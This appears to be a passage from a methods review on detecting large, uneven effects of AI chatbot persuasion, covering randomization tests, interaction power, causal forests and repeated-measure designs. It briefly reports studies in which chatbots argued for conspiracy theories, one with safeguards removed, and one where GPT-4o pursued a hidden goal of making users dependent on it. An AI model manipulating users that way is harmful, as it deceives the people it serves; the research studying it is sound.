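Fan and Park show that rank invariance gives the individual effects the smallest spread of any pairing the data allow. Assuming it therefore favors the conclusion that everyone moved by a similar amount. In population D with 12 points of noise, the estimated share of people who moved more than 40 points would be 1.6%, when the true share is 5%. In population C, the estimated share who moved more than 20 points would be 0.2%, when 10% of people moved by 30.

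## Tests built to find a few large effects

The bounds in the previous section assume a trial with unlimited participants. In a trial with a few hundred people per group, sampling error can hide a few large effects. Another family of tests, based on the random assignment, gives a lower limit on the number of people whose beliefs a chatbot changed a lot, and this limit is valid even in small trials. Researchers can focus these tests on the few largest changes.

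### Random assignment as the only source of chance

Randomization inference, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1935, treats each participant as having two fixed change scores, one with the chatbot and one without. Only the assignment of participants to groups is random. Most other statistical tests treat the participants themselves as a random sample from a large population.

Suppose an experiment randomly picks three of six people to talk to a chatbot. There are 20 possible groups of three. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone, all six people would give the same ratings whichever group was picked, so the same three would always have the highest change scores. Only one of the 20 groups contains those three. If the three highest scores all come from the chatbot group, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

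This calculation doesn't assume that ratings follow a normal distribution. It remains valid even if people answer carelessly or choose round numbers or the ends of the scale, because it treats their scores as fixed. If two people have the same score, a random draw decides who ranks higher.

The test's hypothesis is that the treatment has exactly zero effect on every person. Critics have long objected that this is too implausible to be worth rejecting. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, answer this objection by proving that many of these tests are also valid for a more useful hypothesis, that nobody's effect is above a chosen number of points.

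### Did anyone move by more than 20 points?

Suppose a trial has 100 people, 50 of whom talk to a persuasive chatbot. To test the hypothesis that it moved nobody by more than 20 points, subtract 20 from every treated person's change score, leave the control scores alone, and rank all 100 values. Suppose the six largest all belong to treated people. If chance alone decided who held those six places, the probability would be

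50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 × 45/95 ≈ 0.013

The same figure applies if the chatbot moved some people by less than 20 points, or pushed them the other way. If it moved nobody by more than 20, subtracting 20 from each treated person's score leaves that score no higher than it would have been without the chatbot. If treated people still hold the top six places after the subtraction, they would also hold them if nobody had talked to the chatbot. But the six people who would score highest without the chatbot are the same whatever the draw, and the draw had only a 1.3% chance of putting all six in the treated group. So either the draw was unusual or the chatbot moved at least one person by more than 20 points.

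Researchers have to choose the number six before seeing the data. They could instead require at least 15 of the 20 largest values to belong to treated people, which has a probability of about 0.011 by chance alone. But if they checked both rules and reported whichever one indicated an effect, the false alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%.

### From one person to a minimum number

Caughey and colleagues extend the test to the hypothesis that the chatbot moved at most k people by more than 20 points. Under this hypothesis, k people can have effects of any size, so we can't infer from their scores what they would have answered without the chatbot. The test therefore makes the assumption most favorable to the hypothesis by moving the k treated people with the largest change scores to the bottom of the ranking. It then checks whether treated people still hold the top six places.

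Suppose the highest change score among the controls is 31, and nine treated people have scores above 51. After subtracting 20 points, those nine still rank above every control. Setting aside three leaves six treated people at the top, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that at most three people moved by more than 20 points. Setting aside a fourth leaves five, which is too few to reject the next hypothesis. We therefore conclude with 98.7% confidence that at least four people moved by more than 20 points.

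A shortcut for the six-largest rule is to count the treated people whose scores exceed the highest control score by more than the threshold, then subtract five. The table shows the results for several thresholds in the same invented trial.

| Threshold for the effect | Score needed to outrank every control | Treated people above that score | Minimum number moved by more than the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
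| 0 points | 31 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 points | 41 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 points | 51 | 9 | 4 |
| 40 points | 71 | 2 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means only that the test can't establish a minimum. The two people with scores above 71 may well have moved by more than 40 points.

Caughey and colleagues prove that all the limits hold at once with the stated confidence. Researchers can therefore examine any number of thresholds, even ones chosen after seeing the data, without correcting for multiple tests.

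The limits apply to everyone in the trial, including controls, whose effects are the changes the chatbot would have caused in them. Chen and Li later showed that the same minimum holds for the treated group alone. In the example, at least four of the 50 treated people moved by more than 20 points, which is a stronger result than four of all 100 people in the trial.

Caughey and colleagues apply their method to a comparison of 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who lived nearby. With 90% confidence, at least 15 of the 40 would have more cells with chromosome gaps if exposed than if not, and for at least nine of them the increase would be 5 percentage points or more. Exposure was not random, so these figures depend on the assumption that matching people by age, drinking and smoking made the two groups comparable. A persuasion trial with random assignment doesn't need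 that assumption.

### Giving more weight to the top of the ranking

A test based on the six largest scores leaves out most of the data, which helps only if the chatbot's effects are concentrated among a few people. The next table compares it with an ordinary test of means, for trials with 200 people per group and the running example's 12 points of noise. Both tests are used to check whether the chatbot moved anyone toward its position, and both have a 1.5% false-alarm rate.

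| Population | Chance that comparing means detects an effect | Chance that the six largest scores detect an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A: everyone +3 | 62% | 7% |
| D: 5% +60 | 42% | 95% |

In population D, about ten treated people move by 60 points. This raises the treated group's mean by only 3 points, and it also increases the spread of scores, which makes the mean less precise. But these people fill almost all of the highest ranks. In population A, the chatbot raises every treated score by 3 points, which changes the mean by the same amount but hardly changes who ranks highest.

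The six-largest rule still needs at least six treated people at the top. With 50 people per group, population D would usually supply only two or three, so the test would nearly always fail. One careless control participant who drags the slider to the far end can also interrupt the run of treated people at the top, even if ten treated people really moved by 60 points.

A more robust approach uses everyone's rank but gives the highest ranks most of the weight. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed this in *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007), building on earlier tests that give low responses nearly equal weight and higher ones steeply increasing weight. He used a statistic that W. Robert Stephenson and Malay Ghosh developed in 1985. It takes every possible group of, say, ten people from the trial and counts the groups in which a treated person has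 the highest score. Someone whose belief changed dramatically will have the highest score in almost any group that includes them.

With teams of two, this test is almost the same as the standard Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which weights each person in proportion to their rank. In a trial with 100 people, the highest scorer counts about twice as much as the person in the middle. With teams of ten, the highest scorer counts about 840 times as much as the person in the middle, but only 2.7 times as much as the person ten places below the top. One stray control near the top therefore does less damage to this test than to the six-largest rule.

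In simulations with 120 people, Caughey and colleagues found that the difference-in-means and Wilcoxon tests almost never detected positive individual effects when the average effect was zero or negative. Tests with larger teams often detected them, so they could pick up large belief shifts even when a backlash among other people offsets those shifts in the average.

Tests with very large teams lost much of their power when the simulation included one person whose score was extremely high with or without the treatment, while the power of tests with moderate teams hardly changed. Caughey and colleagues suggest teams of ten.

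In the benzene data, the lower limit on the largest individual effect depended heavily on the choice of test. For chromosome breaks, another kind of damage, the limit was 5.9 percentage points using the test with teams of ten, 2.0 when comparing means, and practically zero using the Wilcoxon test.

Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber later developed a related test for situations where only extreme outcomes matter. *Increasing Power for Observational Studies of Aberrant Response* (2019) explains the test and adapts it to studies of stunted growth. Researchers first define an extreme outcome. Everyone without one gets a rank of zero, and those with one are ranked among themselves. The hypothesis being tested is that the treatment has no effect on anyone who would have an extreme outcome in at least one condition, treated or untreated. In a persuasion trial, researchers could define a final rating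 of 90 or more for a conspiracy theory as extreme. If a chatbot moved people from 60 to 95, that would count as an effect, but a move from 20 to 50 would not.

### Combining several weightings

The best team size depends on how the effects vary, which researchers don't know in advance. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, use the data to choose the size without raising the false-alarm rate. They calculate the statistic for several team sizes, put the results on a common scale and keep the largest. They then compare it with the largest values they would expect under the possible random assignments, so the p-value accounts for having tried several sizes.

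In the simulations with 100 people, small teams worked best for finding the largest effects when treated scores varied less than control scores, and large teams worked best when treated scores varied more. The combined test did nearly as well as the best single team size in both cases.

They also reanalyze an experiment in which 164 teachers took courses on teaching electric circuits and 69 others served as controls. The outcome was the change in each teacher's score on a knowledge test, so the data have the same form as change scores in a persuasion trial. The table shows a 90% confidence lower bound on the share of teachers who benefited.

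| Test | Minimum share who benefited |
|---|---|
| Teams of 2 | 34% |
| Teams of 6 | 52% |
| Teams of 10 | 50% |
| Teams of 30 | 21% |
| Combined | 50% |

The 233 teachers were assigned separately at seven research sites. When Kim and colleagues take the sites into account, two versions of the combined test give minimums of 31% and 34% for the share of teachers who benefited, and the single tests give 23% to 28%. They emphasize a different analysis, which treats the experiment as a single draw among all the teachers. In that analysis, the combined test suggests about half benefited, while an unlucky choice of team size would suggest a small minority. A minimum of about a third is better supported than a half because it follows the actual design. Both analyses count a benefit of any size.

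### Getting closer to the sharp bounds in large trials

Even with a huge number of participants, these rank tests can give limits well below the sharp bounds from the previous section. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, fix this with a test based on the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative curves, as in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but calculated from ranks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough trial makes the test's limits at least as informative as the sharp bounds, up to an error that shrinks as the trial grows. In one of their simulations, the new test's limits came close to the sharp bounds as the number of participants grew to 100,000, while those from the Wilcoxon test and from teams of six remained visibly lower.

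Their method has a simple interpretation. It estimates the sharp minimum share from the data and subtracts a margin for sampling error. In a large trial with N people in each group, the margin is approximately

√(−ln α / N)

where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 1,000 people per group and a rate of 1.6%, the margin is about 6.5 percentage points. In population D, the sharp minimum for effects above 20 points is only 3.4%, so the test would usually find no large effects at all.

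The six-largest rule does better in a trial of that size, but it gets worse as the trial grows because the highest control score keeps rising. The next table gives typical limits for the treated group in population D, where 5% of people move by 60 points. Both methods use the same false-alarm rate.

| People per group | Minimum share moved by more than 20 points, six largest scores | Minimum share, Du and Li's method |
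|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 2.7% |

Du and Li's method is therefore not the best choice for detecting large effects on a few people in a trial with 1,000 people per group, although it extracts more information from a very large trial. Combining several statistics, as Kim and colleagues do, is more promising for trials of ordinary size.

Apart from rare tails, the new method can also help in moderately large trials. Du and Li apply it to an experiment that randomly assigned 2,200 people to vocabulary or mathematics training. They conclude with 90% confidence that at least a fifth of the participants would score at least one point higher on a vocabulary test after vocabulary training than after mathematics training. The Wilcoxon test and the test with teams of six couldn't establish this.

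Subtracting each person's score on an earlier vocabulary test, which amounts to using change scores, raised the lower limit for the median effect from −3 to −2 points but reduced the lower limit for the largest effect from 3 to 2 points. An adjustment that improves the limit for typical effects can therefore make the largest effects slightly harder to detect.

### Using the tests in persuasion trials

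The examples in these papers come from toxicology and education. The AI persuasion findings in the earlier sections are based on averages, flip rates and, for Costello and colleagues, exceedance curves with a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Researchers could find out how many people a chatbot moved by more than 20 or 40 points by applying the newer tests to any trial with random assignment, a control group and individual ratings. The second *Just the Facts* experiment, which had 203 controls, meets these requirements.

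In the main experiments of Costello and colleagues, both groups talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the tests would compare the effects of two persuasive conversations. They could show that at least a certain number of people would have ended up more than 40 points higher after arguments for a conspiracy theory than after arguments against it. Someone who would have risen by 25 points after the arguments for it and fallen by 20 after the arguments against it would count, even though neither change exceeds 40 points.

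The tests also count changes in ratings, which aren't always changes in belief. As with the variance ratio, the control group needs a conversation as long as the treatment group's. Otherwise, careless answers from tired people could count as large effects.

Even a little dropout can make the six-largest rule fail. Only about five controls left the second *Just the Facts* experiment before the second rating, but if they would have had the five largest changes, the rule could not detect any effect.

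## Predicting who moves most

None of these tests identifies the people whose beliefs changed most. A company that wanted to protect such people, or a campaign that wanted to target them, would have to recognize them before the conversation. Researchers therefore look for characteristics, such as age or trust in AI, that predict larger effects.

### Group averages and individual effects

A *conditional average effect* is the average effect among people who share certain measured characteristics. Trials can estimate it because random assignment also makes treated and untreated people comparable within each such group. For example, the difference between treated and untreated women estimates the average effect on women.

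Suppose half the people in population D have a trait that doubles the chance of a 60-point shift, from 3.3% to 6.7%. Out of 1,000 people, about 33 of the 500 with the trait move by 60 points, and so do about 17 of the 500 without it. The conditional average effects are 0.067 × 60 ≈ 4 points with the trait and 0.033 × 60 ≈ 2 points without it. Nobody moves by 2 or 4 points, but a reader who saw only these averages could easily conclude that everyone moved a little and that people with the trait moved a little more.

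The trait also does little to help find the 50 people who moved. Selecting everyone who has it would include 33 of them, along with 467 people whom the chatbot didn't affect. The individual effects in D have a variance of 171, and the difference between the two group averages accounts for only 1 of that.

Better predictors would narrow the search for the people who moved most, but wouldn't settle whether a few people moved a lot or more people moved less. If all 50 people who moved by 60 points belonged to an identifiable tenth of the population, the average effect in that tenth would be 30 points, the same as if everyone in it had moved by 30. We could conclude that at least one person there moved by 30 points or more, but not how many did. If no measured trait predicted who moved, every group defined by those traits would have an average effect of 3 points, even though 50 people had moved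 by 60.

### Sixteen times the sample

When an effect differs between groups, statisticians speak of an interaction between the treatment and the trait. Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose N people take part, half of them talk to the chatbot, half have the trait, and scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard errors are then:

average effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

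effect within one half of the sample: 2σ/√(N/2) = 2.83σ/√N

difference between the two halves' effects: √2 × 2.83σ/√N = 4σ/√N

The difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

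The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and defended it in a 2023 explanation with the same title. He had turned the problem into an exam question, which asked how likely a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect is to detect an interaction half that size. An 80% chance requires a true average effect of 2.8 standard errors. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it equals 0.7 standard errors and will be statistically significant about 11% of the time.

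The estimates that happen to reach significance also exaggerate the true difference about 3.5 times on average, and a few have the wrong sign. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, which is 2.8 times the true difference of 0.7 standard errors.

In population D, about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point average effect. Detecting the 2-point difference in effect between people with and without the trait would take about 3,600 per group. The multiplier here is 9 because that difference is two thirds of the average effect.

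The multiplier also depends on how researchers define the size of an interaction. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, measures size as a correlation, so an interaction half the size of the main effect needs only 4 times the sample. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because a difference between groups that is half the average effect has a correlation only a quarter as large. *is the power to test an interaction effect* (2019) traces a similar disagreement to how a regression codes the groups.

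The research methods blog Data Colada gives the example of a follow-up study that tests whether some condition weakens an effect found earlier. If the first study had 100 participants and the condition reduces the effect by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 participants.

### Searching through many traits

Researchers usually measure many characteristics, which gives them many chances to find a difference that isn't there. In a trial of population A with 400 people per group, the chatbot moves everyone by exactly 3 points, so no trait can predict a larger effect. If the researchers compare effects across 20 unrelated traits that each divide the sample in half, they still have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The largest of the 20 differences will typically be about 3.6 points, such as an apparent effect of 4.8 points in one half and 1.2 in the other.

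Data Colada suspects that many published interactions arose this way, and gives the made-up example of a researcher who rescues a failed study by splitting participants at the median of their fathers' ages. It also describes a subtler mistake, in which researchers find a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant one in another and conclude that the effects differ. Estimates of 4 and 2 points can fall on opposite sides of the significance cutoff without differing significantly from each other, so the test has to compare the two effects directly.

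Preregistration limits the search to a list of traits that researchers publish before they see the data, ideally with the direction they expect for each. They can then correct for the number of tests. Sample splitting lets researchers search more freely. They look for promising traits in one part of the data and estimate the differences in a separate part. A difference that arose by chance in the first part will usually shrink or disappear in the second. Splitting leaves a smaller sample for each step, though, and estimating interactions already requires a large one.

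### How a causal forest works

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics and their combinations at once and builds sample splitting into the search.

1. The program draws a random subsample of participants and divides it into two parts, one for choosing groups and one for estimating effects.
2. In the first part, it tries splitting people on each available characteristic at many possible cutoffs, such as trust in AI above or below 5 on a seven-point scale. It keeps the split that makes the treatment's estimated effect differ most between the two sides.
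3. It splits each side again in the same way, and stops when the groups become small. The result is a decision tree, and the final groups are its leaves.
4. It sorts the second part of the subsample into these leaves and uses only those people to compare treated and untreated participants.
5. It grows hundreds or thousands of such trees from different random subsamples.
6. To estimate the effect for people like one particular participant, it gives the most weight to those who most often land in the same leaf, then takes the weighted difference between the treated and untreated among them.

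A single tree is unstable, since replacing a few participants can change its first split and everything below it. Averaging many trees makes the estimates more stable. The program can estimate each participant's effect using only the trees it grew without that participant, so that their own answers don't influence the estimate. Researchers can then sort participants by estimated effect and test whether the difference between treated and untreated people is larger among those with high estimates.

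The output is a conditional average effect, though it can look like an individual effect because each person gets a number. In population D, a perfect forest given only the trait from the earlier example would assign 4 points to half the people and 2 to the rest, and would not assign 60 to anyone.

### Trust in AI and the conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues ran a causal forest on the combined data from their four conspiracy experiments. Because those experiments had no group without persuasion, they compared people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory with people whose chatbot argued against it. The estimated gap was 17.5 points among the quarter hardest to move and 39.1 points among the quarter easiest to move.

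This gap adds the expected rise after arguments for the theory to the expected fall after arguments against it. A gap of 39 could mean a rise of 30 and a fall of 9, or the reverse. If the two were equal, each would be just under 20 points for the most movable quarter. Drift shared by both groups cancels out, so the missing control group doesn't distort the gap. But someone worried about chatbots that spread conspiracy theories would want to know the rise alone.

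The range also partly reflects which AI model people talked to. The forest's inputs included the study and the model as well as personal characteristics, and the models differed a lot. The table adds up the published average changes, excluding GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
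| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.55 | 10.98 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |

The forest used only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, which raises the gap in the first row to about 19 points. About a quarter of the sample talked to one of the last three models, and about a fifth were in the first row. So a forest that sorted people only by which model they talked to would produce a gap of about 20 points in the bottom quarter and about 40 in the top quarter, nearly the whole published range of 17.5 to 39.1. People may well differ in how easily they are persuaded, but that range is weak evidence of it unless it also appears among people who talked to the same model.

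The estimates for individual traits are more informative, because Costello and colleagues scaled them within each study. The strongest personal predictors were attitudes toward AI:

| Characteristic | Difference in the gap per standard deviation (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | +5.4 | below .001 |
| Frequent use of AI | −4.2 | below .001 |
| Education | −1.6 | .042 |

Political identification, social and economic conservatism, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with the gap. Women moved more than men, mainly when the chatbot argued against the theory (4.1 points more). When it argued for the theory, the difference was not significant, so the larger gap for women is weak evidence about who is vulnerable to a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories.

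Trust in AI and frequent use of it have opposite associations with the size of the gap, although people who use AI often probably tend to trust it. If the two estimates can be added, someone one standard deviation above average on both would have a gap only 1.2 points larger than average. The gap varied more with the theory than with any personal trait. It was an estimated 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.

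Costello and colleagues label the pooled forest exploratory. The results for trust and frequent use would remain significant after correcting for the dozen or so traits they examined, but the result for education would not. Trust also wasn't randomized, and people who trust AI more may differ in other ways that make them easier to move. Making someone more suspicious of AI therefore wouldn't necessarily protect them.

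### No reliable moderators in a political experiment

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested similar traits in a preregistered experiment and did not find these patterns. Its 1,523 American participants each considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the software randomly assigned them to a model that leaned conservative or liberal on that topic, to a neutral model, or to no conversation. Some of the partisan models had instructions to argue their side, while the others discussed the topic naturally. After three minutes, participants chose "support" or "oppose".

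Models that argued a side shifted answers by 10.6 percentage points more than models that talked naturally, which had no detectable effect. The researchers had registered six characteristics that might strengthen or weaken persuasion. Five were trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the number of news sources a person used. After correction for multiple tests, none of these five significantly changed how persuasive the models were, whether the researchers analyzed all conversations together or the two kinds separately.

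Without the correction for multiple tests, some traits would have appeared to predict persuasion. For example, political interest predicted more persuasion by models that talked naturally (p = .038) and less by models that argued a side (p = .049). Aldahoul and colleagues treat this as noise. The models that talked naturally had no persuasive effect on average, so it would be hard to explain why a trait strengthened their influence.

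The sixth characteristic was whether the model argued against the participant's own party. The researchers had predicted that this would make no difference, but people moved 6.1 percentage points less when the model opposed their party. This result remained significant after correction in the combined analysis but not in either kind of conversation separately, and in the pilot study the effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers could see this reversal because they had kept the pilot participants out of the final sample. They want the result replicated before anyone treats it as established.

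### A susceptibility questionnaire

Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure how persuadable people are in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) used one of them, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, in three experiments in which students discussed science and logic questions with an AI advisor. Within individual experiments, scores on the scale were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the advisor persuaded the students.

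In the three experiments combined, a person one standard deviation higher on the scale was 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the advisor's answer. People one standard deviation above and below average would differ by about 8 points. That difference is real, but too small to be much use in predicting what any one person will do.

Most of the scale's predictive power came from one of its ten parts, need for cognition, which is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it resisted more, and each additional standard deviation reduced the advisor's success by 3.9 percentage points and the shift in confidence toward its answer by 3.6. No other part survived correction for multiple tests. Need for cognition did so for the shift in confidence but just missed the usual cutoff for the advisor's success (p = .054). Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent,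 information-dense argument takes effort that some people are less willing to make.

Knowledge of the subject didn't have the same effect. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade.

How sure people were of their answer to a question mattered much more than any of these traits. When people had the right answer, advisors arguing against it succeeded an estimated 82% of the time with those who were 50% confident and 60% of the time with those who were 90% confident. When people had the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. The same person can be sure about one question and unsure about the next, so low confidence can predict a large shift on one question without showing that the person is easy to persuade in general.

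These results have two weaknesses as evidence about susceptibility. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just changed their minds several times may have influenced how persuadable they said they were. The analysis also relates traits to people's answers after an advisor tried to persuade them, not to the difference between persuaded and unpersuaded groups. People who don't enjoy thinking hard might be more likely to change their answers even without an advisor.

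### Why the findings differ

The findings on trust in AI may conflict less than they seem to, because the political experiment could easily have missed an effect as large, relative to the average, as the one in the conspiracy experiments. In the conspiracy experiments, each standard deviation of trust added 5.4 points to an average gap of roughly 28, or about a fifth.

Compared with hearing no partisan argument, hearing a chatbot argue for the conservative side multiplied the odds of taking that side by 2.16, and hearing one argue for the liberal side multiplied them by 0.65. The ratio of the two is 3.3, or 1.2 on the regression's logarithmic scale. A fifth of that is about 0.23. The published result for belief in the models' neutrality implies a standard error of about 0.13 for a trait of this kind. If the same holds for trust, the experiment had about a 40% chance of detecting an effect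 of 0.23 before the correction for multiple tests, and about a 20% chance after it if no other trait mattered.

The study's design contributed to this low power. Participants gave one yes-or-no answer per proposal and no rating beforehand, so the data couldn't show whether a trusting opponent had moved from firm to hesitant opposition. Many conversations were with models that had no effect on people's answers, so there was no effect for trust to strengthen. Costello and colleagues had about two and a half times as many participants, a 100-point scale, ratings from before the conversation, and chatbots that argued hard for one side.

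Topic may matter too. People who are unsure whether a conspiracy theory is true have little to go on except the chatbot's evidence, so their trust in the chatbot plausibly affects how much they accept. On gun control, most people already know where their party stands. But the experiments differed in topic, design and choice of participants, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Randomly assigning participants from the same pool to discuss either a conspiracy theory or a policy, with the same model and rating scale, would separate them.

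Jones and colleagues used a questionnaire that measured general persuadability, so their results add little to the dispute about trust. The results do suggest that a single experiment can easily miss predictors of this size, because the questionnaire became a reliable predictor only when they pooled three experiments.

Trust in AI plausibly predicts larger average effects in conversations about conspiracy theories, and need for cognition plausibly predicts resistance on reasoning questions. The evidence for each comes from only one kind of topic. The political experiment's null result doesn't rule out large differences between individuals, because it tested six characteristics and people could differ for reasons unrelated to any of them.

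### Predicting one person's change from the conversation

A more direct test is to predict each person's change in belief and compare it with the actual change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

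The researchers then gave four language models the full transcript, the belief and the first rating, and asked each to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 and was highest for GPT-4o. Most programs designed to detect manipulative language had correlations close to zero with the size of the change, and the best reached 0.14.

Despite a correlation of 0.46, the errors were large. The models' root mean squared error was 20 to 22 points, while actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22. Always predicting no change would have missed by 15.7 points on average, the average absolute change. GPT-4o's predictions missed by an average of 14.3 points. Those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B missed by 15.9 and 16.6, slightly worse than predicting no change.

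Some of the correlation may not reflect any insight into persuasion. Because of regression to the mean, the first rating alone predicts part of the change. If ratings are equally spread out before and after, the strength of that correlation is

SD of changes / (2 × SD of ratings)

With changes of 22 points and a typical spread of 27 points in the ratings, this gives 0.41. A rule that predicted movement toward the middle of the scale could then do about as well as the four models without using the conversation.

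Personal information hardly improved the models' predictions. In a second round, Shen and colleagues added each participant's age, education, personality scores, moral values, trust in AI and frequency of AI use. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453. Only DeepSeek V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. The models were not trained on other participants' results, so they had no data from the experiment on how trust or personality relates to persuasion. A model trained on such data might make better use of the profiles, but it would need a large sample for the same reason that estimating interactions does.

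Suppose a company used complete conversations to predict how much each user's beliefs had moved, then flagged the 5% with the largest predicted changes. If predicted and actual changes were both normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.46, only about one in five flagged users would be among the 5% who moved most, and the company would miss about four fifths of that group.

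## Repeated measurement of the same person

Knowing exactly who moved most in one conversation isn't enough to tell who will move most in the next. In population D, the chatbot moves 50 people in every 1,000 by 60 points. They could be the same 50 people on every topic, or everyone could have a 5% chance of such a shift in each conversation. A trial with one conversation per person would produce the same data in both cases.

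Five conversations per person, each on a different topic, would distinguish the two cases. In the first, the same 50 people shift by 60 points all five times and the other 950 never do. In the second, about 226 people shift at least once, but only about 23 of them more than once. Only the first case involves *susceptibility*, a person's lasting tendency to be moved more than others, so a company could identify the 50 susceptible people and protect them. In the second case, more than four times as many people have a large shift, and their earlier conversations would not predict it.

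### The parts of a change score

Suppose each person discusses several topics with a persuasive chatbot. The change score of person i on topic j then has these parts:

change score = average + person part + topic part + person-by-topic part + noise

Δᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + tⱼ + (pt)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The average change over all people and topics is μ. The person part, pᵢ, is how much further person i moves than other people, whatever the topic. The topic part, tⱼ, is how much further people move on topic j than on other topics. The person-by-topic part covers reactions specific to one person on one topic, as when someone who resists most arguments is easily persuaded about nutrition. Noise is everything else, including retest noise.

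If people differ in susceptibility, those who move far on one topic tend to move far on others. The correlation between the same people's change scores on two topics therefore shows how much of the variation in those scores comes from stable differences between people. With 12 points of retest noise, the correlation in population D would be 0.54 if the same 50 people moved every time, and zero if everyone had the same 5% chance of moving on each topic.

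The person-by-topic part is harder to separate from noise, because the same person has to discuss the same topic more than once, and the second conversation starts from a belief that the first may have changed. If all five conversations take place in one sitting, someone in an agreeable mood may move further in every one, and the mood will look like a lasting trait. Spreading the conversations over several days avoids this.

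Doctors use a similar design, the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient receives each treatment several times. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* points out that a set of these trials can separate real differences in how patients respond from other variation. If patients' responses hardly differ, there is little reason to look for genetic markers that predict them. Persuasion researchers could likewise measure how much susceptibility varies before searching for traits that predict it.

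### Why some conversations must be unpersuasive

*Response heterogeneity* (Norbury and Seymour, 2018), a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that each patient must receive both the treatment and the placebo more than once. Each participant in a persuasion experiment therefore needs several neutral conversations as well as several persuasive ones.

Some people's ratings tend to rise when they are asked again, regardless of what happens in between. The ratings of someone who always answers cautiously at first and more boldly the second time might rise by 6 points after an argument about taxes, 6 after one about vaccines and 6 after a neutral conversation about cats. Without the neutral conversation, the model's estimate of that person's susceptibility would include those 6 points. Researchers can remove them by subtracting the person's average change after neutral conversations from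 their average change after persuasive ones.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a large Italian dataset, has no such safeguard. In the study, 770 adults each talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks and rated how much each conversation had changed their opinion. Someone who habitually picks high numbers would look susceptible, and there were no neutral conversations to expose the habit. Each person also kept the same topic throughout, such as climate change or math anxiety, so researchers can't tell from the data whether someone is easy to persuade in general or only on that topic.

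Norbury and Seymour add that the design works only if each treatment wears off before the next one starts, and they doubt that psychological therapies do. The effect of an argument may also last. Using a new topic each time helps, but people still remember how the chatbot argued and whether it turned out to be right.

### How many conversations it takes

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. With n persuasive conversations per person, it is

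reliability = person variance / (person variance + remaining variance / n)

Suppose susceptibility has a standard deviation of 6 points and everything else has one of 14, which could be 12 points of retest noise combined with about 7 points of person-by-topic differences. Assume also that everyone discusses the same topics and that nobody's ratings have a general tendency to rise or fall. Then

one conversation: 36 / (36 + 196) ≈ 0.16

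five conversations: 36 / (36 + 196/5) ≈ 0.48

Even after five conversations per person, slightly more than half of the variation in people's averages is unrelated to susceptibility. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 22 conversations. Subtracting each person's average over neutral conversations adds more noise, so five persuasive and five neutral conversations give a reliability of only about 0.35.

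Finding out whether susceptibility varies at all is much easier. A trial in which about 320 people each had two persuasive conversations would have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.16. It could establish that some people are more susceptible than others, but it would not identify them.

For an individual, the usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which combines the person's own results with everyone else's. If the overall average is 3 points and someone averages 23 over five conversations, the best estimate of their lasting average is 3 + 0.48 × 20, or about 13 points. If the 23 came from a single conversation, the estimate would be about 6.

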